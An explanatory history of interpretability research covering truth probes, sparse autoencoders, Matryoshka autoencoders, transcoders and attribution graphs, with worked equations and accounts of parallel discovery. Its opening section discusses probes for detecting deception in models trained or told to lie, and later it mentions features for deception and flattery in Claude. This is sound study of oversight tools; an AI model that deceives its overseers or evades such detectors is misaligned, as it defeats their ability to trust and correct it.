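*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a flaw in how researchers train and interpret truth probes. If every training example comes from a model that was told to answer correctly and did, the true answer is always the same as the *prescribed* answer, so researchers can't tell from the labels which one the probe has learned. When the model is told to answer falsely, the two are opposites. A probe with an AUC of 0.376 for truth, the average one 2026 study found after further training the models, has an AUC of 0.624 for the prescribed answer.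 A score below chance may therefore mean that the probe was tracking the prescribed answer, not that the model's representation of truth disappeared. This problem is separate from the weakness Cooney found in detectors on models trained to lie.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) describes the use of probes in a commercial model to detect misuse by users. This is easier than detecting deception in one respect, because people can label examples of misuse without knowing what the model believes. Much of the work on deception still happens outside the frontier labs. AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, provided computing power for *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), and *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) began as a project on a training course.

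### How independent the groups were

The best case for parallel discovery is a pair of papers from 2023, one published by Azaria and Mitchell in April and the other by the Harvard group about six weeks later, in June. Both teams trained classifiers on labelled activations and found that these distinguished truth from falsehood more accurately than the model's own answers did. Neither paper cites the other, but both cite contrast-consistent search, so they share an earlier source.

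The link between the Harvard group and Turner's is less clear. Turner and colleagues write that the Harvard group developed its method independently. The Harvard paper appeared less than a month after the forum post, which left little time to copy the idea and run the experiments. The paper cites the post, but in a version that also mentions Llama 2 and so dates from July or later.

The October papers built openly on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and compared their results with activation addition. Marks and Tegmark reused some of the same statements, and they describe their study of the difference of means as going beyond the Harvard group's. They thank Oam Patel, one of the Harvard paper's two lead authors, and Li and colleagues had thanked Marks in June. The two October papers came out too close together for either to have copied the other's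 finished text. However, the Harvard paper had already reported their main shared finding, that the best classifier can be a poor way to steer a model.

Levinstein and Herrmann also had ties to the people they criticised. They thank Azaria and Mitchell for code and data, and they thank the Center for AI Safety, where Zou's project was based, for computing resources.

Anthropic's contact with this work is harder to assess. The Harvard group thanks Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at Anthropic, for discussions. The October 2024 revision of Turner's paper lists one author, Monte MacDiarmid, at Anthropic, but doesn't show where he worked when the group began its work. Anthropic itself used a difference of means to compute the persona vectors it published in 2025.

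## Sparse dictionary learning on language models, from 2021

Sparse dictionary learning tries to recover all the directions a model uses from unlabelled activations, including ones nobody thought to look for. To find a truth direction, by contrast, researchers had to choose truth as the concept and collect examples of it. Academics applied sparse dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021. In 2023 an outside group and Anthropic developed a simpler form, the sparse autoencoder, in parallel. In December 2024 two more groups published the same improvement to sparse autoencoders within days of each other.

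### From word vectors to toy models

The method came to language models through word embeddings. One earlier analysis split the vector for "apple" into 0.09 of a "dessert" direction, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT" and 0.42 of other things. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, did the same for activations from every layer of BERT. They modelled each activation $x$ as

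$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's directions, $\alpha$ lists how much of each direction is present, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Most entries of $\alpha$ have to be zero.

One direction came to represent "left" in the sense of "departed". By layer 4, it alone was enough to distinguish the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The group also found a direction they had not expected, which responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres.

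The group came from Facebook, Berkeley and New York University. It included Bruno Olshausen, who had co-developed sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the brain's visual cortex works.

Anthropic gave the method a new purpose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze several features into fewer numbers and then recover them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

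where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. With five features and two numbers, the result depended on how often the features were on. When they were always on, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was off 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The paper then listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. Elhage and colleagues called the second approach "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", but warned that a large model might need a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer it described. They thought the effort was worthwhile because a complete list of features might let researchers show that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone.

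Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the second approach at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used artificial activations, which the researchers had built from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations without showing it the directions, then measured how many it had recovered:

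$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_k \cos(g_j, d_k).$$

For each true direction $g_j$, this measure finds the learned direction $d_k$ closest to it, then averages how closely the pairs align. A perfect score is 1. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the activations well using the wrong directions.

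The results on a real language model were much weaker. Dictionaries of different sizes learned different directions, so the team could not say whether any of them were right. Sharkey later suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. He also regretted a mistake in scaling the sparsity penalty, which made good settings harder to find.

### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

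A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $c$, one for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder then adds the directions together in those strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$c = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i c_i\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ have length one, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises

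$$L = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\alpha \sum_i c_i}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how heavily training penalises the total strength. If the directions could be any length, the autoencoder could avoid most of the penalty by using long directions and tiny strengths.

Suppose the activation has two entries and the dictionary has three directions, 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same directions, $b_d$ is zero, and every entry of $b_e$ is $-0.1$. For the activation $x = (2, 0.2)$:

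1. Multiplying $x$ by each direction gives $2$, $-0.83$ and $-1.17$.
2. Adding $b_e$ gives $1.9$, $-0.93$ and $-1.27$.
3. The ReLU leaves $c = (1.9, 0, 0)$, so only the first direction is on.
4. The decoder returns $1.9\,d_1 = (1.9, 0)$.

The reconstruction is off by $(0.1, 0.2)$, so the squared error is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sparsity penalty is $0.19$ and the total loss is $0.24$.

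The strengths $(2.9, 1, 1)$ would rebuild the same point, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But they sum to $4.9$, so the total loss would be $0.54$. When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has entries, many sets of strengths rebuild the same point, and the penalty makes the loss lowest for those with the smallest sum.

The penalty also tends to make sparse autoencoders underestimate how strongly a feature is present. For example, if the number to rebuild is 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the best strength is 1.5, which gives a loss of $0.5^2 + 1.5 = 1.75$. A strength of 2 would rebuild the number exactly but give a loss of 2.

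Yun's group had searched for the best feature strengths for each activation over many steps, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder, the weaker method, partly because it can handle far more data. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model itself can't use, since solving the problem exactly is too hard for a single layer of a network.

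### Two papers, nineteen days apart

After *Toy Models*, Anthropic explored all three strategies at once before focusing on autoencoders. It spent a lot of time trying to train models whose neurons each had one meaning. This failed because training can favour a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with a different next word. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to the first two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

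The outside group had concentrated on autoencoders from the start. The two teams ended up with nearly the same method, applied to different parts of very different models:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public date | 15 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | A one-layer model trained for the study |
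| Activations | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 entries) | MLP neurons (512 entries) |
| Activations used in training | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the activation's length | 1 to 256 times (up to 131,072 directions) |
| Encoder and decoder | Share one matrix | Separate matrices |
| Directions that stop responding | Left as they are | Reset during training |

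The outside group used larger language models than Anthropic did. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a forum post by one of its members, estimates that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the outside group's two Pythia models. But Anthropic trained its autoencoders on at least 160 times as much data. A single run by the outside group took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

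Both teams tested whether people or models could interpret the directions. Cunningham and colleagues used a method OpenAI had published that spring. GPT-4 read passages where a direction was active and wrote a description, which GPT-3.5 used to predict where the direction would be active in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, the dictionary's directions scored far better than single entries of the residual stream, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost gone by the last layer.

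Even in the early layers, individual scores varied widely. The first five directions in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the last had the sensible description "legal terms and court case references".

Anthropic's team had Claude do the same task and had a person independently grade a random sample of neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader could not guess what it represented. The median dictionary feature scored 12, which indicated a confident and specific explanation. The team also studied a few features closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

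Both teams tested whether the directions affect the model's behaviour by changing them and watching the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a direction that responded to apostrophes, the model became less likely to write "s" next. In the test with names such as Bob and Vanessa, they needed fewer edits with their directions than with principal components to bring the model's answer equally close to the target. When Bricken and colleagues fixed their Arabic feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model wrote Arabic script instead.

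Only the outside group traced features from layer to layer, finding the earlier features that led to a prediction of a closing bracket. Anthropic's model had just one layer, so its team could not do the same. The team cited the outside group's results on deeper models as a reason to think its own results would generalise.

Anthropic compared two models trained from different random starting points. For the median feature, the closest match in the other model had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The team also found *feature splitting*, in which a feature in a small dictionary divides into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A dictionary of 512 directions had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers couldn't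 explain the third until they decoded the examples and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text.

Neither dictionary captured everything in the activations. When the outside group replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words its prediction is spread across) rose from 25 to 40. In Anthropic's model, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The two measures are not directly comparable.

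Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, wrote a replication that the company published with its paper. He trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that many of its features were interpretable. For the median feature, the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, which suggests that forcing them to be equal, as the outsiders had and Anthropic had not, is a mistake for MLP activations. The outsiders had noticed that this constraint sometimes gave worse results on MLP activations, though not in the residual stream.

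### Who knew what

The outside paper acknowledges feedback from Adam Jermyn, but the teams had more contact than that. Anthropic's paper thanks four of the five outside authors for detailed comments and calls them colleagues who carried out a "parallel investigation". The forum post comparing the papers says both teams were "pleasantly surprised" to learn of each other's work. It also says both followed the lead of the Conjecture report, although the post's author didn't know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic.

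The Conjecture report thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments. A forum post from June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, mentions that Bricken had replicated the report's results on artificial data. About ten months before it published, Anthropic therefore knew that the method could recover known directions. The company was already training autoencoders on activations when the report came out, and Bricken had published work in 2022 showing that a related kind of autoencoder learns sparse features, so Anthropic had not simply picked up the idea from Conjecture. Bricken and colleagues credit Conjecture with focusing on the approach while Anthropic was still treating it as one of several.

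Both papers therefore partly follow up on the Conjecture report. Their parallel discovery was that the method works on a real language model, which Conjecture had tried and failed to show.

The outsiders' lead on that result was also longer than nineteen days, at about three months counting from the earliest public version. On 5 July 2023 a forum post by Logan Smith, one of the group, tentatively reported more than 600 features with a single meaning in a small language model. Another post on 17 July reported that the features beat the alternatives on OpenAI's test. Anthropic's work was probably well advanced by July too, since its paper is long and its experiments were large, but no public record shows when it first had the result.

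Sharkey, who supervised the outside paper, later estimated that the Conjecture report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He took the two papers as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results. The lower end of his range is plausible because Anthropic was already working on autoencoders.

### Claude and GPT-4

After 2023, the main question was whether the method would work on a large model, and outsiders could no longer keep up with the labs. Bricken and colleagues had calculated that a dictionary 100 times the size of a 10,000-neuron layer would need about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the language model. They noted that frontier labs were good at engineering problems of this kind. Labs also had more staff. Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic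 interpretability worldwide, and 17 of them were on its own team.

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, flattery and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these last features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

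Larger dictionaries had a higher share of features that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens: about 2% in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many working ones.

In June, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, keeping only the $k$ largest feature strengths for each activation and setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly and avoids the usual penalty on strengths, which makes ordinary autoencoders underestimate them. Both labs found that results improved predictably with scale.

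The two lab papers also had personal links to the outside group. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the 2023 outside paper, had joined Anthropic and was an author of the Claude paper. Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, had given feedback on drafts of the outside paper, which also thanks two of his co-authors for discussions about its experiments. In July 2024, Chris Olah wrote in an Anthropic update that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem. By then he had moved on to the problems that came after it.

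*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, praised the work but questioned whether features mean what their names suggest. It argued that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. From a rough reading of a graph, it estimated that the name fits only the very strong activations, which are less than 10% of the total. Anthropic's paper had already acknowledged that weaker activations are less specific, but argued that strong ones have the most effect on the model. That is a reasonable defence when researchers use the feature to steer the model, but it helps less when they use it to detect the concept.

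### The second pair: Matryoshka autoencoders

*Feature absorption* is related to feature splitting but more troublesome. Suppose that any text about an animal adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation, and that a text about a dog also adds $(0, 1)$, giving $(1, 1)$. An autoencoder could represent the dog with an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. But it could also use a single direction pointing at $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a strength of 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the single direction, so the "animal" direction comes to respond to every animal except dogs, and anyone relying on it to detect animals would miss the dogs.

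In December 2024 Noa Nabeshima posted a remedy on LessWrong, and within days Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda posted nearly the same one. Both used the name "Matryoshka", after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. The autoencoder has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first few directions in the dictionary, then a larger set, and finally all of them:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i c_i,$$

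where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ directions. In the example, suppose "animal" comes first and the sum covers $m = 1$ and $m = 2$. With "animal" and "dog" both on, the first reconstruction misses by $(0, 1)$ and the second is perfect, so the loss is $1 + 2\alpha$. With the shortcut, the first reconstruction is empty and misses by $(1, 1)$, so the loss is $2 + 1.41\alpha$. The honest version wins whenever $\alpha$ is less than about 1.7. General concepts therefore tend to settle at the front of the dictionary and remain active when a more specific one is present.

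Nabeshima drew the sizes of the nested sets at random during training, while Bussmann's group fixed them in advance. Neither could have copied the other's finished work, including the experiments, in only a few days. But the shared name suggests that both drew on a 2022 machine learning method called Matryoshka representation learning, which trains a vector so that its first few entries are useful alone. Nabeshima had already commented on the Conjecture report in 2022, and Nanda had replicated Anthropic's paper in 2023. By late 2024 many researchers knew that splitting and absorption were problems, and anyone who also knew the 2022 method had what they needed to arrive at the solution.

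Other parallel results from this period are harder to find. In a March 2024 report, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in a small network trained to play Othello. Another team had already obtained extremely similar results on the same network, but saw no need to write them up after reading the report. Merton argued that many apparent singletons are really multiples in which some researchers abandoned their work. This case would have looked like a singleton if the second team hadn't mentioned its results.

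### Whether the features are useful

The Othello result was an early sign of trouble, because researchers already knew from probes that the network represented the board. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* posed a more general challenge by applying the method to untrained transformers with random weights. By an automated test, the features from these models were about as interpretable as those from trained models, across different layers and model sizes.

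Anthropic's 2023 paper had included a similar check and reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic shuffled the weights of its one-layer model and found many features that responded to a single word and others that nobody could make sense of. The two results may be compatible. A feature that responds to one word is very easy to describe, so it may get a high automated score, while a person reading through the features would notice that it is trivial. If so, the 2025 result undermines the scores more than the autoencoders. This matters more for the outside paper of 2023, which relied heavily on such scores, but it doesn't affect the experiments in which either team changed a feature and saw the output change.

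The most influential criticism came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, which had released hundreds of free autoencoders for the company's open models in 2024. In March 2025 the team reported disappointing results on a practical task and announced that it would give this research lower priority. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that the detector had not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few of an autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. An autoencoder trained on chat data closed only part of the gap.

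This test arguably favoured the probe, because somebody had already decided to look for harmful intent and had labelled examples of it. There is little reason to expect an unlabelled method to win under those conditions. The 2025 position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* makes this argument, and recommends using autoencoders to find concepts that researchers did not think of, rather than to detect or change ones they did. Anthropic's base64 feature is a modest example, since nobody would have trained a probe for encoded text without first knowing that the model treated it differently.

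This defence gives up much of the original ambition. *Toy Models* aimed for a complete list of features so that researchers could rule out dangerous ones, and a method that finds some interesting surprises can't provide that. DeepMind's result also suggests that the reconstruction loses information that matters in practice, which would be a weakness in any use. But a single task is a narrow basis for judging a method, and the team did not claim that autoencoders were useless.

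Interpretability researchers often argue about their methods in this way. *Methodological disaster zone* is a Stanford researcher's commentary on a comic song that mocks sparse coding among other methods. The researcher writes that people in the field do more hand-wringing over methods and minor setbacks than those in any other area of AI. The researcher denies that interpretability is in worse shape than the other areas, and thinks all of them would benefit from more introspection.

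Sharkey had raised a deeper objection before most of these results. He suspected that sparse autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate in the data but may not be the ones the network uses, and that the features are probably too fine-grained. One response is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests this on the toy model from 2022, where the correct decomposition is known. Each column of $W$ matters only when its feature is on, so a successful method should split the weights into one simple piece per column. Passing this test is weak evidence that a method will work on large models, as Conjecture had found with its own artificial data.

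Anthropic continued to work on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026 its *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant, the turn-averaged autoencoder, developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers. The company had also put much of its effort into transcoders, which predict what a layer does instead of rebuilding what it contains.

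## Transcoders and circuit tracing, from 2024

A sparse autoencoder can show that "Copenhagen" is active before an MLP layer and "Denmark" after it, but not how the layer computed one from the other. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the layer's computation in steps a person can follow. Anthropic described the idea in January 2024, in a short note without measurements. By the end of May, a MATS group and a team at Fudan University had each published working transcoders with detailed results. In 2025, Anthropic used an extended version to trace how Claude reaches its answers.

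### Why autoencoders stop at the MLP

An MLP is hard to trace because its neurons have thresholds. Suppose a neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Raising its input from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 raises its output by 0.5. The effect of one feature therefore depends on the neuron's other inputs. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and an autoencoder's feature usually combines many of them.

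Researchers could estimate one feature's effect on another for a particular text, but the estimate might not hold for other texts. The forum post *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* trained autoencoders on either side of an MLP in Pythia-70M, then trained a set of sparse connections between the two. Despite the thresholds, it modeled a large fraction of the features as simple weighted sums of earlier ones.

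A transcoder does the whole job with one network. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. If $x$ is the residual stream entering the MLP and $y$ is what the MLP adds to it, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f, \qquad L = \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the sparsity penalty makes a transcoder's thresholds easier to interpret than an MLP's, even though the ReLU still gives every feature a threshold. Only a few features are on at once, and most of them mean something, so a researcher can see which thresholds matter and why.

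### A fixed weight and a changing strength

Let $d_i$ be the direction that an earlier feature writes to the residual stream, and $e_j$ the direction that a later feature reads from it. The earlier feature's contribution to the later one is

$$\underbrace{f_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the text}} \times \underbrace{(e_j \cdot d_i)}_{\text{fixed}}.$$

Suppose the later feature detects semicolons in academic citations and reads the direction $e = (1, 2)$. Three earlier features feed into it:

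| Earlier feature | Writes | Fixed weight | Strength in a citation | Contribution | Strength in computer code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolon | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Inside brackets | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, −2) | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −6 |
| Total | | | | 7 | | −2 |

The later feature activates at strength 7 in the citation and is off in the code, because the ReLU turns $-2$ into zero. Researchers can calculate the weights 2, 3 and −4 without running the model on any text, and then predict how the feature will behave on texts they haven't tried. Attention can also carry a feature over from another token. This adds another factor, the amount of attention that token receives, which also depends on the text.

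### Who had what by when

Anthropic published the idea as "Predicting Future Activations", one of many short notes in its January 2024 update. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah had tried three variants, including the one above. Both MLP variants gave interpretable features, though the team couldn't yet say whether these were better or worse than an autoencoder's. They did identify the main advantage of a network that reads from and writes to the residual stream, which is that it makes circuits (sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour) much easier to analyse. Anthropic asked readers to treat the update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

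On 30 April 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published the first detailed public account of transcoders in a forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. The post came out of a MATS project that Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, had mentored since the winter. It included a transcoder for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a comparison with autoencoders, a method for tracing circuits, and free code. In June the group expanded it into a paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

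The MATS work was an acknowledged follow-up. The post credits the idea to Anthropic's note and to Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, and the paper thanks Batson for the discussion that inspired it.

The Fudan paper, which appeared in May, is harder to classify. Ge and colleagues call transcoders "a new method", and they cite neither Anthropic's note nor the MATS post. Some of them had published a cruder way to get around the thresholds a few months earlier, by freezing each neuron as on or off, so they had their own route to the idea. In their appendix, they also call the network a "Skip SAE", which is probably left over from an earlier draft and would mean that they built it before adopting the word "transcoder".

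However, the Fudan group reports in the same appendix that it trained with "ghost gradients", a trick for reviving features that have stopped responding. Anthropic had introduced the trick in its January update, on the same web page as its note on transcoders. The Fudan group may have picked it up from shared code without seeing the page, but "no contact" would be too strong a grade. The MATS and Fudan groups look independent of each other. Their results came out within weeks of each other, and the MATS paper doesn't cite the Fudan one even in a revision from November 2024.

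| Public date | Work | What it had shown | Credit for the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Anthropic's note | Interpretable features; no measurements | – |
| 30 April 2024 | Dunefsky and colleagues, post | Comparison with autoencoders; circuits in GPT-2 | Anthropic and Marks |
| May 2024 | Ge and colleagues | Circuits through both MLPs and attention in GPT-2 | None |
| June 2024 | Dunefsky and colleagues, paper | A larger comparison; the greater-than circuit | Anthropic and others |

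### Comparisons with autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues at MATS expected transcoders to do worse than autoencoders, because a transcoder has to learn both what the layer computes and a sparse way to describe the result. But when they trained eight of each on one layer of GPT-2 small, with different sparsity penalties, the transcoders preserved the model's predictions as well as or slightly better than autoencoders with the same number of active features.

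Errors built up when the group replaced every MLP at once, raising the model's loss from 3.59 to 4.23 and its perplexity from about 36 to 69.

Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In the June paper, the group judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 for autoencoders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

EleutherAI's comparison came out more clearly in favour of transcoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), published in January, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues advised researchers to stop training autoencoders on MLP outputs and use transcoders instead. They also proposed the *skip transcoder*, which adds a direct path from input to output:

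$$\hat{y} = W_D f + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b.$$

According to the summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), transcoders and skip transcoders both had higher average interpretability scores than autoencoders. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed the layer's output less accurately, and adding a skip path fixed this without lowering the scores. However, whatever goes through the skip path isn't divided into features, so that part of the computation remains unexplained. The scores also came from the kind of automated test that rated features from untrained models almost as highly as those from trained ones.

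A test with a known answer avoids the second problem. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLPs are sparse by design, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the true directions. Transcoders beat autoencoders on every measure, at two levels of sparsity and with two other ways of enforcing it. But the MLPs in this model compute

$$y = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

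where TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries. This is almost exactly the formula for a transcoder, so the test favours transcoders from the start. An ordinary MLP may not have a sparse description this neat.

### Circuits in GPT-2

To check whether transcoders could explain something new, the MATS group tried to work out what a feature detects without reading any text that activates it. They could see which earlier features contributed to it and which words in the vocabulary would activate those earlier features. For feature 355 in layer 8, they traced the contributions back to features for semicolons and concluded that it detects semicolons in academic citations. The restriction matters because people who see examples first can easily convince themselves of a pattern that isn't there.

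The June paper then applied transcoders to a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17", the model assigns higher probability to endings above 37. Other researchers had already traced this behaviour to certain attention heads and late MLPs. In one of those MLPs, the transcoder had features that respond to a range of starting years and raise the scores of later years. When the group kept only a few units and deleted the rest, transcoder features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons did. The complete set of neurons is still more accurate, because the transcoder only approximates the layer.

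GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and gives the same answer if the first two names swap places. Researchers had treated the two sentences as one task because the same attention heads handle both. Ge and colleagues at Fudan found that the features are completely different, which earlier methods had missed. When "Mary" follows "and", the model retrieves the name as the second of two joined names, and when "Mary" comes first, it retrieves the name as the likely main topic. They call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one pair of sentences.

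### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Anthropic returned to the idea in March 2025 with far more computing power. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

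JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins together everything that feature $i$ writes, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose.

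Models often repeat a concept in layer after layer, which makes circuits long. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced that chain to features in the first layer.

The researchers' largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the small model's MLPs with its transcoder but kept its attention layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts that the model got wrong and easy ones, where its confidence was over 80%, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text.

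Half is too low for a reliable substitute, so the team corrects the replacement for each prompt by adding back the transcoder's errors and freezing the attention pattern. The output then matches the original model's exactly. Because the correction guarantees this match, it isn't evidence that the features are right.

From this corrected version they draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Each link is a feature's strength multiplied by a weight, as in the table above. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic is essentially the same as that of Dunefsky's group. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes by about nine-tenths and the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

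In one prompt, the small model had to finish the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", given the N. In the graph, features for the other three words led to features for saying their first letters, which led to a feature for saying "DAG". Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for saying its first letter.

The same kind of test on Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 gave less consistent results. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

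Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after several layers.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap is that a graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. Anthropic's own 2021 methods could already explain this prediction better. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this gap makes the graphs essentially useless. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns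 to the graphs.

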